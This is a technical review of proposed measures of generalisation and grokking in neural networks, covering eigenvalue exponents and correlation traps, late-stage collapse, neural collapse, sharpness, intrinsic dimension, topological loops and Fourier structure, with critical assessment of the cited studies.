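A smaller alpha means a heavier tail. When $\alpha = 2$, eigenvalues ten times as large are 100 times less dense; when $\alpha = 4$, they are 10,000 times less dense. If $k$ eigenvalues lie above the start of the tail, the usual estimate is

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln(\lambda_i / \lambda_{\min})}.$$

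The value of $\alpha$ can depend heavily on where the tail starts. Suppose the six largest eigenvalues are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the tail starts at 1, the five eigenvalues above it give $\alpha = 1.76$. If it starts at 4, the two above it give $\alpha = 4.18$. With a true power law and enough eigenvalues, both starting points would give about the same $\alpha$. WeightWatcher, an open-source program that Martin wrote, automatically chooses the start that gives the closest match between the fitted and actual distributions.

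The theory interprets alpha as follows:

| Alpha | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Above about 5–6 | Close to random, with little structure from the task |
| Between 2 and about 5–6 | Correlations have built up, and the layer tends to generalise better |
| Near 2 | Ideal |
| Below 2 | Overfitted to the training data |

The lower limit of 2 is fixed, while the upper limit is looser because it depends on the shape of the matrix. A later extension of the theory compares $\alpha = 2$ to the boundary between two phases of matter, with good generalisation on one side and overfitting on the other. Prakash and Martin accept that the correspondence is not strict. Some very well-trained networks have layers with $\alpha$ far above 2, and a layer with $\alpha$ near 2 may still generalise poorly.

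### Correlation traps

A heavy tail in the eigenvalue spectrum can arise because the weights are correlated with one another or because a few of them are very large. Martin and Mahoney illustrated the second cause with a matrix of independent random numbers drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Its eigenvalues looked much like those of a trained layer in AlexNet, an early image network.

Moving every weight in the matrix to a random position separates the two causes, because it destroys the correlations but keeps all the values. The eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix should then follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. A correlation trap is an eigenvalue that still lies above that distribution's upper edge after shuffling, by more than random variation would explain in a matrix of that size.

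A single large weight can create a trap. If the shuffled matrix contains a weight $w$, its largest eigenvalue is at least $w^2/N$. In a 200 × 200 layer, this bound exceeds the upper edge, $4s^2$, once $w$ is more than about 28 times the standard deviation $s$.

The name is therefore misleading. Shuffling destroys the original arrangement of the weights, so the number of traps depends only on their values and on chance. It mostly reflects whether some weights are unusually large, and does not measure how the layer combines them.

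### Training for ten million steps

Prakash and Martin's main experiment reused the small MNIST task from *Omnigrok*, again with starting weights multiplied by eight. The network had three layers of weights, with 200 neurons in each of its two hidden layers. Training accuracy levelled off between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and test accuracy peaked at about step 1,000,000. Prakash and Martin continued training to step 10,000,000, by which time test accuracy had fallen to about 50%.

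*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, by the same authors, extends this work and is the source of the trap counts below. The measurements come from the end of each phase.

| Measure | Plateau | Peak | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Alpha, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Alpha, average of the two | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
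| Traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Traps, first layer, with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Traps, second layer, with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The abstract of the extended paper overstates the collapse by describing it as a return to chance. Guessing would score about 10% on MNIST, so 50% accuracy is still well above chance. With weight decay, test accuracy fell only slightly after its peak and then held nearly steady.

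*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses the word "anti-grokking" differently, for a way of splitting the modular addition table that prevents grokking.

### How other measures behave in the collapse

Anti-grokking is a harder test for a measure than grokking. A quantity that drifts in one direction can follow the rise in test accuracy, but it can't follow both the rise and the fall. Prakash and Martin put the weight norm and Golechha's three measures to this test:

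- **Weight norm.** Without weight decay, it kept growing as test accuracy rose and then fell.
- **Activation sparsity.** The share of activations below a small threshold rose for most of training, with a slight dip near peak accuracy. A similar dip appeared with weight decay, where no large collapse followed.
- **Local circuit complexity.** It stayed low during the collapse, as it would in a network that generalises.
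- **Absolute weight entropy.** It fell sharply during the collapse, although Golechha had linked a sharp fall to generalisation.

Large weights probably explain the fall in entropy. During the collapse, the first layer contained a weight of about −14.8, which alone contributed about −40 to the entropy.

Some of these measures change during the collapse, but no specific value marks it. For example, in a run with starting weights multiplied by four instead of eight, the weight norm averaged 16.8 while the network generalised and 27.6 during the collapse. The same objection applies to alpha on MNIST, which falls from one phase to the next and identifies the collapse only because the theory supplies a threshold of 2. The claim therefore depends on whether that threshold is right.

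### Does a threshold of 2 work?

On MNIST, the network generalised best when its average alpha was 2.9, not the supposed ideal of 2. The text of the extended paper gives the value at the peak as about 2, but also states that alpha reaches 2 only late in training, after traps have emerged and test accuracy has fallen.

The timing of alpha's fall is also uncertain. In 2025, Prakash and Martin reported that alpha fell below 2 before the collapse and could serve as an early warning. In the extended paper, they place the same fall just after the significant drop in test accuracy, which would make alpha a lagging indicator.

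The extended paper adds a small transformer trained on addition mod 113. The table gives test accuracy averaged over checkpoints in each phase, and alpha and traps averaged over the transformer's eight weight matrices.

| Measure | Plateau | Peak | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Alpha | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

The average alpha at the peak is very close to 2, as the theory predicts. But four of the eight matrices are below 2 at that point, with values from 1.56 to 1.92, so they are overfitted by the theory's standard, although the network has 97% test accuracy. During the collapse, alpha rises instead of falling, and no matrix in the paper's layer-by-layer results is below 3.17. A threshold of 2 would therefore miss the collapse. The average also doesn't distinguish the collapse from the plateau, where it is almost the same.

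Prakash and Martin suggest that the transformer is strongly overfitted in every phase and that the collapse is a form of forgetting. They also note that the tail is hard to fit because a power law covers this network's whole spectrum, and that traps distort the estimate. The distortion is plausible, but if a network with 97% test accuracy counts as strongly overfitted, it is hard to see what result could count against the theory.

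### Are correlation traps harmful?

Traps have been more reliable than alpha. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) use traps instead of alpha and add a third task, in which an eight-layer transformer learns single facts about made-up entities and has to combine them in pairs. Traps again appeared as test accuracy began to fall. The accuracy curves are averages of ten runs on MNIST and two on each of the other tasks.

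The 2025 paper lists one trap in each of the first two layers at peak accuracy on MNIST without weight decay, but its text reports none before the collapse, and the 2026 papers list zero. The discrepancy matters because a trap would be an early warning only if it appeared before the collapse. Trap counts also do not indicate grokking, since in the later results they are zero both on the plateau and at the peak.

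Prakash and Martin tested what produces the traps by editing the weights of a collapsed network and then shuffling them 50 times.

| Edit before shuffling | Average number of traps |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 |
| Subtract each layer's average weight | 36.4 |
| Set a few of the largest weights in each layer to zero | 22.8 |

Their earlier papers had linked traps to a large shift in the average weight. Removing the average barely changes the number of traps (second row), which counts against this link. A handful of very large weights accounts for about 40% of the traps (third row).

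To test whether a trap does harm, the researchers remove it from the shuffled matrix, move the weights back to their original positions and measure test accuracy again. Removing some traps lowers the test error, removing others raises it, and removing the rest makes no difference. Without test data, they can score a trap by how much removing it changes the network's output probabilities on random inputs. On the three tasks, the rank correlation between this score and the change in test error was between 0.71 and 0.90. But the score measures only the size of a trap's influence, so finding out whether the trap is harmful or useful still requires labelled examples.

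A simplified theory also allows for both outcomes. Prakash and Martin use Li and Sonthalia's result on linear regression with $c$ times as many features as training examples. One direction in the inputs is relevant to the answer and has $1+\gamma$ times the variance of the others. It stands out from the noise when $\gamma > \sqrt{c}$. It raises test error when $\gamma < c(c-2)$ and lowers it when $\gamma$ is larger. With $c = 4$, a detectable direction is harmful if $\gamma$ is between 2 and 8, and helpful above 8. The model supports the account of traps only by analogy, because it concerns a strong direction in the data, not in a shuffled weight matrix.

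The best evidence that traps do harm comes from an experiment in which Prakash and Martin took a collapsed MNIST network with 50.3% test accuracy and trained it for another 3,000 epochs. Ordinary training left test accuracy at 50.8%, while repeatedly removing traps raised it to 64.5%. This suggests that traps cause part of the collapse. However, changing the largest weights by a matched amount raised accuracy to 58.9%, about 60% of the extra gain. Much of the benefit may therefore come from correcting oversized weights, which can be found without computing eigenvalues. Both edits left accuracy well below the 89% averaged by the run with smaller starting weights while it generalised.

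### Criticism and rival explanations

Researchers outside this group have questioned whether the tail follows a power law at all. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, ran statistical tests on eight weight matrices from trained image networks and rejected a power law in six of them. In one layer of VGG19, another image network, the estimated exponent changed from about one to about two further along the tail, so no single value described it. They conclude that the exponent is only a heuristic for comparing spectra, not a genuine property of the tail. This weakens the case for giving an exact value of alpha, such as 2, a special meaning.

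Thamm and colleagues also found that a layer's spectrum can look random even when the layer has learned something. They scaled the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network so that its weights would barely change during training. The eigenvalues of its second hidden layer stayed close to the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, yet the network reached 50.4% test accuracy, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary version. Resetting that layer to its initial weights reduced accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something useful during training.

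The shape of a matrix also affects its alpha. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, point out that the eigenvalues of a random matrix bunch together as it becomes less square. A well-trained layer with 512 rows and 100 columns can therefore have a high alpha and look undertrained. They correct for this by cutting every matrix into overlapping blocks of the same proportions and pooling the eigenvalues before fitting. In the MNIST network, the first layer is 784 × 200 and the second is 200 × 200, so part of the difference between their alphas may come from shape alone. Shape can't explain the fall in alpha within one layer, because a layer's shape doesn't change during training.

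Almost all the evidence on anti-grokking still comes from Prakash and Martin, who used a program that Martin wrote. Truong and colleagues discuss the effect, but their runs stop by step 50,000, far too early to test it. No independent group appears to have repeated the long runs.

The cause of the large weights is also unresolved. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes one way long training without weight decay can go wrong. With cross-entropy loss and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct output exceeds the others by about 16, rounding sets its gradient to exactly zero while the other gradients stay nonzero. The imbalance makes parts of the network grow exponentially until the training loss spikes. Computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removes the spikes. This mechanism can't explain the collapse on MNIST, where Prakash and Martin used squared error and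 64-bit arithmetic.

Their optimiser, AdamW, may still contribute to the large weights behind the traps. After a long period of tiny gradients, it can magnify later steps, in some settings by a factor of around 100,000. Repeating the runs with a different optimiser would help to show whether AdamW contributes to these weights.

### What alpha says about the computation

Alpha describes how unevenly a layer's weights act across directions. In the theory, this unevenness reflects how strongly the weights are correlated. Like effective rank, alpha depends only on singular values, so it does not identify an algorithm.

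A measure based on the known solution to modular addition is more informative about the collapse. The network represents numbers as waves, and the same three frequencies are strongest in its embedding in all three phases. In the checkpoints that the extended paper analyses, these frequencies carry about 28% of the embedding's energy on the plateau, 89% at the peak and 12% in the collapse. The collapsed network kept traces of this solution, but most of its embedding no longer followed it.

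## Neural collapse, flatness and the shape of hidden representations

Some measures describe how a network arranges examples in a hidden layer, such as how tightly each class clusters or whether the points form a loop. Effective rank and alpha don't show where any particular example is placed. Flatness is a separate property, which means that the loss barely changes when the weights change slightly. It often appears alongside tight clusters late in training, but interventions have shown that networks can generalise without tight clusters, and that training a network away from flat solutions makes it generalise later and less well.

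### Neural collapse

The last hidden layer turns each input $x$ into a list of numbers, its representation $\phi(x)$. The output layer then multiplies this by a weight matrix $W$ to get a score for each class. In many classifiers trained well past the point of fitting their data, the representations settle into a symmetric pattern known as neural collapse, which has four parts:

- All training examples of a class have the same representation, the class centre.
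- The class centres are equally far from their common average and spread as widely as possible around it. Seen from that average, any two centres are 120° apart with three classes and about 96° apart with ten.
- The output weights for each class point from the average towards that class's centre.
- The network assigns every input to the class with the nearest centre.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, measure how close a network is to this state by

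$$\text{NCC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a \neq b} \frac{V_a + V_b}{d_{ab}^2},$$

where $d_{ab}$ is the distance between the centres of classes $a$ and $b$, and $V_a$ is the sum of the squared distances of class $a$'s training examples from their centre. A low value means tight, well-separated clusters. Suppose that one class has representations at −1 and 1 on a line, and another has them at 9 and 11. Then $V$ is 2 for both classes, the centres are 10 apart, and the pair contributes 4/200 = 0.02. If every example moves to within 0.1 of its centre, the contribution falls to 0.0002.

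The evidence on when NCC falls relative to generalisation is mixed. Han and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of a modular arithmetic table for a million steps. NCC began to fall while the network was still memorising and fell sharply when the network generalised, so a falling NCC does not by itself indicate generalisation.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, found a closer match in timing on the small MNIST task from *Omnigrok*. They divided the variance within classes by the squared length of the longest representation. At every strength of weight decay they tried, this ratio fell as test accuracy rose, long after the network had fitted its training data. The two studies differ in task, architecture and formula, so it is unclear which explains the difference in timing.

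Sakamoto and Sato also proved why tighter clusters should help. With two classes and no biases, the error rate on new examples of one class is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + m^2/v},$$

where $m$ is the distance of that class's average representation from the decision boundary, on the correct side, and $v$ is the variance of new examples around that average. If $m = 3$ and $v = 1$, the error is at most 10%. If $v$ falls to 0.1, it is at most about 1%. This makes tight clusters sufficient for a low error, provided that the average is on the correct side, but a network with loose clusters could still have a low error.

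Another theorem shows that, under assumptions about the network's design and starting weights, the training loss becomes small within a time proportional to $1/\eta$, and the variance within classes becomes small within a time proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Weak weight decay therefore allows a long gap between fitting and collapse, but the theorem does not prove that there must be a gap, because it limits only how late collapse can come. In the experiments, stronger weight decay made both collapse and generalisation happen earlier, but weight decay changes much else in a network besides its clusters.

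### Sharpness and why it needs rescaling

A solution is flat if small changes to its weights barely change the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. The loss function on new data differs slightly from the one on training data, much as if the weights had moved a little, so a flat solution might keep a low loss on new data.

Like the weight norm, plain sharpness can change when the function does not. For example, a network with one ReLU neuron has the output $v \cdot \text{ReLU}(ux)$. It is trained with squared error on a single example, $x = 1$ with target 1. Both networks in this table have $uv = 1$, so they compute the same output for every input.

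| $u$ | $v$ | Loss | Loss after adding 0.1 to $v$ | Loss after raising $v$ by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Adding the same amount to $v$ makes the bottom network look 100 times sharper. Adaptive sharpness avoids this by changing each weight in proportion to its size, as in the last column. Adaptive sharpness is closely related to the measure that scored best in the table from Jiang and colleagues' study of small image networks.

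In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness still predicts test error in a wider range of networks. The coefficients below are Kendall's $\tau$ between sharpness and test error, so a positive value means that flatter solutions tend to have lower test error. Some settings have two values because they computed sharpness with and without first standardising the network's output scores.

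| Networks compared | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | Strongly positive among networks with the same data augmentation; 0.30 or −0.36 when pooled |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Not strongly positive even within such groups; −0.68 without standardising |
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Close to zero or negative |
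| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained with captions, fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful relation on ImageNet; negative on collections of unusual images |
| 50 versions of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on one task | At most 0.04 |

The sign of the correlation between sharpness and generalisation seems to depend partly on whether a high learning rate helps or hurts. Networks trained with higher learning rates tended to have lower sharpness. A high learning rate often helps a ResNet trained from scratch, but during fine-tuning it can destroy useful features that the model already has. Lower sharpness can therefore accompany better or worse generalisation, which is another case of confounding by hyperparameters.

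Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied a simple model with known answers. In this model, a suitable version of average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the worst-case version equals the largest coefficient. Average sharpness is a good guide to test error if the true rule uses few features, while worst-case sharpness is a good guide if the rule uses many features about equally. The right definition of sharpness therefore depends on the data, and in practice nobody knows the data well enough to choose the definition.

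### What happens when researchers prevent collapse or flatness

Han and colleagues use relative flatness, which combines the curvature of the loss with the size of the weights in a single layer. For the output layer of a network trained with cross-entropy loss, they compute it for each training example as

$$\kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2\Big(1 - \sum_c p_c^2\Big),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. Confusingly, a low value means a flat solution. Multiplying the representations by 10 and dividing $W$ by 10 leaves $\kappa$ unchanged, so it passes the rescaling test. This formula is an upper limit on the general definition, which is much more expensive to compute.

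But $\kappa$ depends on how confident the network is. Suppose a network with two classes gives the right answer a probability of 0.88. Multiplying its output weights and biases by 4 raises this to 0.9997 and reduces $\kappa$ to about a twentieth of its value, without changing any prediction. A fall in $\kappa$ can therefore reflect growing confidence in answers the network already gets right.

In the modular arithmetic runs, $\kappa$ stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply near the start of generalisation. It marked the transition better than NCC did, but did not predict it.

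The more important experiments changed the loss. To prevent collapse, Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda \cdot \text{NCC},$$

which rewards loose clusters. NCC dipped briefly and then rose throughout training, and the angles between class centres drifted far from the ideal 96°. Training accuracy, validation accuracy (measured on held-out images) and relative flatness all stayed about the same as in ordinary training. Neural collapse is therefore not necessary for generalisation, at least in this network.

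The result holds within a narrow range of penalty strengths. A penalty ten times stronger made training unstable, and one ten times weaker had almost no effect. The network was also fairly weak, with about 78% validation accuracy. Training on randomly cropped and flipped images raised accuracy to 94%, but the penalty then no longer raised NCC. No one has shown that the stronger network can perform well without collapse.

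To prevent flatness, the researchers subtracted a multiple of $\kappa$ from the loss instead, so that training favoured sharp solutions.

| Task | Validation accuracy, ordinary training | Validation accuracy, penalty kept on |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | about 78% | about 60% |
| ImageNet-100, vision transformer | about 43% | about 38% |

When the researchers removed the penalty partway through training, validation accuracy rose sharply to its ordinary level. On CIFAR-10, they removed it at epoch 200, and $\kappa$ fell from about 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training. The resulting curves look like grokking on tasks where it does not normally occur. The researchers also produced delayed generalisation in two small language models fine-tuned to classify sentences by sentiment.

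This is good evidence that the penalty delays generalisation, but less clear evidence that sharpness is the reason. Because $\kappa$ is large only when predictions are uncertain, the penalty favours uncertain predictions on the training data and larger weights. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts directly with cross-entropy loss, and they had to cap the weights and standardise the representations to keep training stable. This conflict could explain the lower accuracy. The recovery also relied on standard regularisation that they applied after removing the penalty.

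The paper's title overstates its results. A network held in a sharp region still reached 60% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 10%, so flatness was necessary for the best accuracy but not for generalisation itself. The abstract's wording, "potentially necessary", is closer to the evidence. Han and colleagues also note that encouraging flatter solutions does not improve accuracy much, perhaps because ordinary training already favours them. It is still unknown whether the findings of Andriushchenko and colleagues apply to relative flatness, which is measured on only one layer.

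A theorem in the same paper suggests why collapse and flatness so often appear together. If a network with $k$ classes has fully collapsed, with its class centres at distance $M$ from their average, then for large $\lambda$ relative flatness is at most about

$$\lambda^2 k^3 M^4 \exp\left(-\lambda M^2 \frac{k}{k-1}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for the scale of the output weights. With ten classes and $M = 1$, doubling $\lambda$ from 10 to 20 lowers this limit from about 1.5 to 0.0001. Collapse alone does not make the solution flat. It gives the network an arrangement in which larger output weights make every training answer more confident, and cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding that.

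Flatness and collapse are also both measured on the training examples, so neither directly measures how a network handles new ones. A network could gather its training examples into perfect clusters and still place new examples in the wrong clusters. The theory behind relative flatness therefore assumes that the training representations are typical of new data. Han and colleagues estimated how typical they were and found that they became more typical only as generalisation began.

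### Cluster separation on held-out examples

One way round this blind spot is to measure the clusters on held-out examples. *ILDR* does this with the ratio of between-class to within-class distance,

$$\text{ILDR} = \frac{\text{average squared distance between two class centres}}{\text{average squared distance of examples from their class centre}} .$$

For the classes at −1, 1 and 9, 11, the ratio is 100/1 = 100. It rises as a network generalises.

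The main experiment used a one-layer transformer on multiplication mod 97, with the detection threshold set at 2.5 times the ratio's value at step 3,000. In all eight runs, the ratio crossed this threshold before test accuracy passed 95%, by an average of 950 steps (standard deviation 250). In single runs on other tasks, the lead was 400 steps for addition, 2,900 for division and 14,800 for the composition of permutations of five objects. On the permutation task, however, the weight norm, which usually lags, also led, by 12,600 steps.

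The lead shrank or disappeared when the network had more training data. Each row here is a single run.

| Share of table used for training | Flag | Test accuracy passes 95% | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12,400 | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| 30% | 3,300 | 3,800 | 500 |
| 40% | 3,500 | 3,000 | −500 |
| 50% | 3,100 | 3,100 | 0 |

The paper's explanation is that clustering and generalisation happen almost together when data are plentiful. The table cannot confirm this. The procedure takes its baseline at step 3,000 and checks the ratio every 100 steps, so it could not have raised the flag before step 3,100, and the networks in the bottom two rows had already grokked by then.

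The lead of 950 steps also depends on the 95% threshold. In another five runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the flag was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%. Four of these are well above chance, so the flag probably tends to appear during the rise in accuracy rather than long before it. Anyone who can compute the ratio also has labelled test examples and could track test loss instead, but *ILDR* does not compare the two.

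The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because the only networks that failed to grok were two whose learning rate the experimenter had cut after they were flagged. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* tests a different detector on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not. The detector tracks the probabilities that a network gives to the right answers on 100 fixed training examples. It fits a simple linear model to their recent changes and raises an alarm when the linear model's error is far above its usual level.

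| Error needed for an alarm | Grokking runs caught | False alarms in other runs | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the usual level, once | 100% | 92% | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, twice in a row | 80% | 50% | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times, once | 40% | 25% | not given |

The rule with the longest lead raised an alarm in almost every run, whether or not the network later generalised. The middle rule was also unreliable across seeds. On another set of runs, it rarely raised an alarm and missed every network that grokked. Until someone tests *ILDR*'s ratio on similar controls, its lead time is weak evidence of how useful it would be as a warning.

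*ILDR* includes an intervention on weight decay or the learning rate when the flag was triggered, but none on the ratio itself. Cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed grokking from about step 5,600 to 16,300 on average, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth prevented it in two of three runs. Both settings affect grokking anyway, so without a comparison that makes the same changes at another time, the results do not show that the moment of the flag was special.

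### Intrinsic dimension of activations

Besides clustering, structure can be measured by the intrinsic dimension of the shape that the representations form. This is how many numbers it takes to specify a position within the shape. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, since an angle is enough to locate each of them, but an effective rank of 2, because a circle extends in two straight directions.

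The usual estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Let $\mu$ be the distance to the second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the nearest. If the points locally fill $d$ dimensions at an even density, the share of points with a ratio below $\mu$ is

$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\frac{\log(1 - F(\mu))}{\log \mu}.$$

The median ratio is 2 in one dimension and about 1.07 in ten, because in high dimensions a point's nearest neighbours are all nearly the same distance away. Researchers estimate $d$ by fitting a straight line to $-\log(1-F)$ plotted against $\log\mu$.

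Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, measured the intrinsic dimension of last-hidden-layer activations in 16 transformers trained on modular division. The dimension for validation examples dropped suddenly as validation accuracy rose. Its lowest value averaged 8.5 in the networks that grokked and 16.2 in those that did not within 40,000 steps. In some runs that had little training data and grokked late, the dimension spiked as grokking began, then fell below its previous plateau. Not all the networks that grokked showed this spike, so it is not a reliable sign of grokking.

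Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, found that the measure can work without held-out data. They trained transformers on addition mod 197 and estimated the dimension around each point from its 64 nearest neighbours among the training examples. The average dimension rose over the first few thousand steps. In the networks that went on to generalise, it then dropped at about the time that validation accuracy started to rise. Training accuracy did not predict which networks would generalise.

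Brown and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, while varying dropout and weight decay. Stronger regularisation always lowered the last layer's dimension, but beyond a certain point validation accuracy fell too. An early layer's dimension was also falling, and the researchers suggest that the network was no longer extracting enough different features. Validation accuracy tended to be higher in networks with a higher ratio of the largest dimension in any layer to the last layer's dimension.

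The estimates are also approximate. Passing points through another layer cannot increase their true intrinsic dimension, yet the estimate often rises in the early layers of a network. None of these studies changed the dimension directly. Dropout and weight decay lower it, but they can affect generalisation in other ways.

### Loops in the embedding

A circle and a line both have dimension 1, but persistent homology distinguishes them by detecting holes. For example, we can space twelve points evenly around a circle of radius 1, join every pair within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, and fill in the triangle between any three points that are all joined.

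When $\epsilon$ is small, the points are separate. At $\epsilon = 0.52$ each point joins its neighbours, and the links form a ring around an empty middle, which is a one-dimensional hole. At $\epsilon = 1.73$, triangles wide enough to span the centre fill the hole. The hole's persistence is 1.73 − 0.52 = 1.21. Points scattered at random also form small rings, but these usually fill in soon after they appear, so their persistence is low.

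Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, looked for such holes in the embeddings of networks trained on addition modulo a prime $p$, where each number is one point. A loop is plausible because the numbers run in a cycle, with 0 following $p-1$. In transformers trained on addition mod 197, the highest persistence stayed near 0.08 during memorisation and rose to 0.20–0.25 at generalisation. Over the same transition, the local intrinsic dimension of a hidden layer fell from 20–25 to about 5. Persistence rose similarly in MLPs and in networks trained with other primes.

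In the transformers, accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the matching changes in topology. The researchers saved checkpoints every 500 steps, so the lag was only two checkpoints. In the MLPs there was almost no lag. The measure therefore confirms that a transition has happened but does not predict it. Tang and colleagues suggest that a transformer learns a working solution first and that its geometry becomes more orderly afterwards.

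The sign depends on which loops the researcher counts and in which layer. These are average Spearman correlations with test accuracy across checkpoints.

| Layer | Highest persistence | Total persistence of all loops |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, embedding | +0.77 | +0.60 |
| Transformer, second layer | −0.23 | +0.80 |
| MLP, embedding | +0.49 | −0.36 |
| MLP, third hidden layer | +0.76 | −0.72 |

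A negative correlation with total persistence is compatible with better organisation, since one strong loop may replace many weak ones. Researchers therefore have to choose the statistic and the layer before looking at the results. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* found that loops usually became less prominent during grokking. It used test examples as its points instead of the embedding, which may explain the disagreement.

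As a control, Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels. Transformers still grokked with up to 10% of the labels shuffled, and the correlations stayed strong. With 20% shuffled, the transformers did not grok, and the correlations fell close to zero. Low correlations are expected when test accuracy barely changes, so the better evidence is that persistence rose less as more labels were shuffled.

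On MNIST, the highest persistence rose slowly and no single loop dominated. There is little reason to expect a dominant loop, because the digits have no natural cycle. The measure seems to suit tasks whose structure includes a loop. Tang and colleagues observed the loops but did not try to create or remove them.

### Representation and readout

All these measures look at hidden representations, but test accuracy also depends on how the output layer uses them. *Two Speeds of Learning* treats these as separate processes. It writes the network as $f(x) = W\phi(x)$ and calls $\phi$ the representation and $W$ the readout. Three of its measures need only the class labels:

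- **Critical dimension** describes the representation. It is the smallest number of dimensions in which flat boundaries can still separate the classes at least half of the time after a random projection. A lower value means that the classes are easier to tell apart.
- **Probe gap** describes the readout. A linear probe is a new output layer trained on the same representations. If it does better on test examples than the network's own readout, the representation contains information that the readout does not use well.
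- **Label alignment** connects the two. It is high when inputs with the same label have similar representations and inputs with different labels do not, which makes it easy for training to improve the readout. A higher alignment on training examples than on test examples means that updates to the readout favour the training set.

The experiments covered modular addition, composition of permutations and sparse parity. In every case, the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy began to rise. Measured on training examples, between 20% and 80% of its total fall came before that point, compared with between 5% and 50% on test examples. It is therefore a progress measure, though in some settings most of its fall on test examples came after that point.

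The difference in alignment between training and test examples was generally largest on the plateau, after training accuracy had reached 100%. It then shrank towards zero as the network generalised, and was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. The paper concludes that grokking occurs because the readout quickly learns to use whatever separates the training examples while the representation improves slowly, and that test accuracy rises only once the representation has caught up.

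This contradicts a strict version of an earlier theory, in which the representation stays almost fixed until grokking starts. The evidence about the readout is less direct because label alignment depends only on the representations. Label alignment shows which way training would push the readout, but it doesn't measure what the readout has learned.

During training, the class centres became more aligned with one another in MLPs and less aligned in transformers. Greater alignment on its own makes classes harder to separate, but both kinds of network grokked, so generalisation was not consistently accompanied by either an increase or a decrease in alignment.

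On the small MNIST task, by contrast, the critical dimension increased and the probe's accuracy fell before test accuracy rose, so training was making the representation worse. With normal starting weights and the full training set, both the delay and these early changes disappeared. *Two Speeds of Learning* therefore calls this case spurious grokking. If that is right, results from this task, including Sakamoto and Sato's, may partly reflect a network recovering from a bad start.

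The paper applies the same analysis to epoch-wise double descent, in which test accuracy rises, falls and rises again during a single training run. Researchers usually produce it by giving some training examples wrong labels. While test accuracy was falling, the critical dimension rose and label alignment dropped, so the representation was getting worse. Throughout, a probe did better on correctly labelled examples than the network's readout. As accuracy recovered, the representations became more aligned with the wrong labels than with the right ones. These results explain the fall better than the recovery, since we would not expect updates driven by wrong labels to raise test accuracy.

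Removing the wrong labels eliminated both the double descent and the warning signs. As on MNIST, this changed the training data, which affects the representation and the readout at once. The result links the unusual curves to how the researchers trained the network, but it does not show that the difference in speed caused them.

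## Fourier structure and measures built on a known circuit

Most of the measures so far can be computed without knowing how a network solves its task. For modular addition, researchers know that trained networks represent numbers as sines and cosines and combine them with trigonometric identities. Researchers can therefore measure how much of this computation a network contains at each checkpoint, then delete it to test whether the network depends on it. How far ahead of grokking these measures change ranges from thousands of steps to almost none.

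### Adding with waves

Addition modulo $p$ works like moving around a clock face with $p$ positions, where going past the last number leads back to 0. We can represent a number $a$ by the angle $wa$, with $w = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, the number of times the angle goes round the circle as $a$ runs through all $p$ numbers. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Such a circle would also explain the loops that Tang and colleagues found in embeddings.

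The network has to give a score to every possible answer $c$. A suitable score is $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the right answer. The network can compute it in three steps:

1. The embedding turns each number into a cosine and a sine, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$.
2. The hidden layers multiply these values together to obtain the cosine and sine of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
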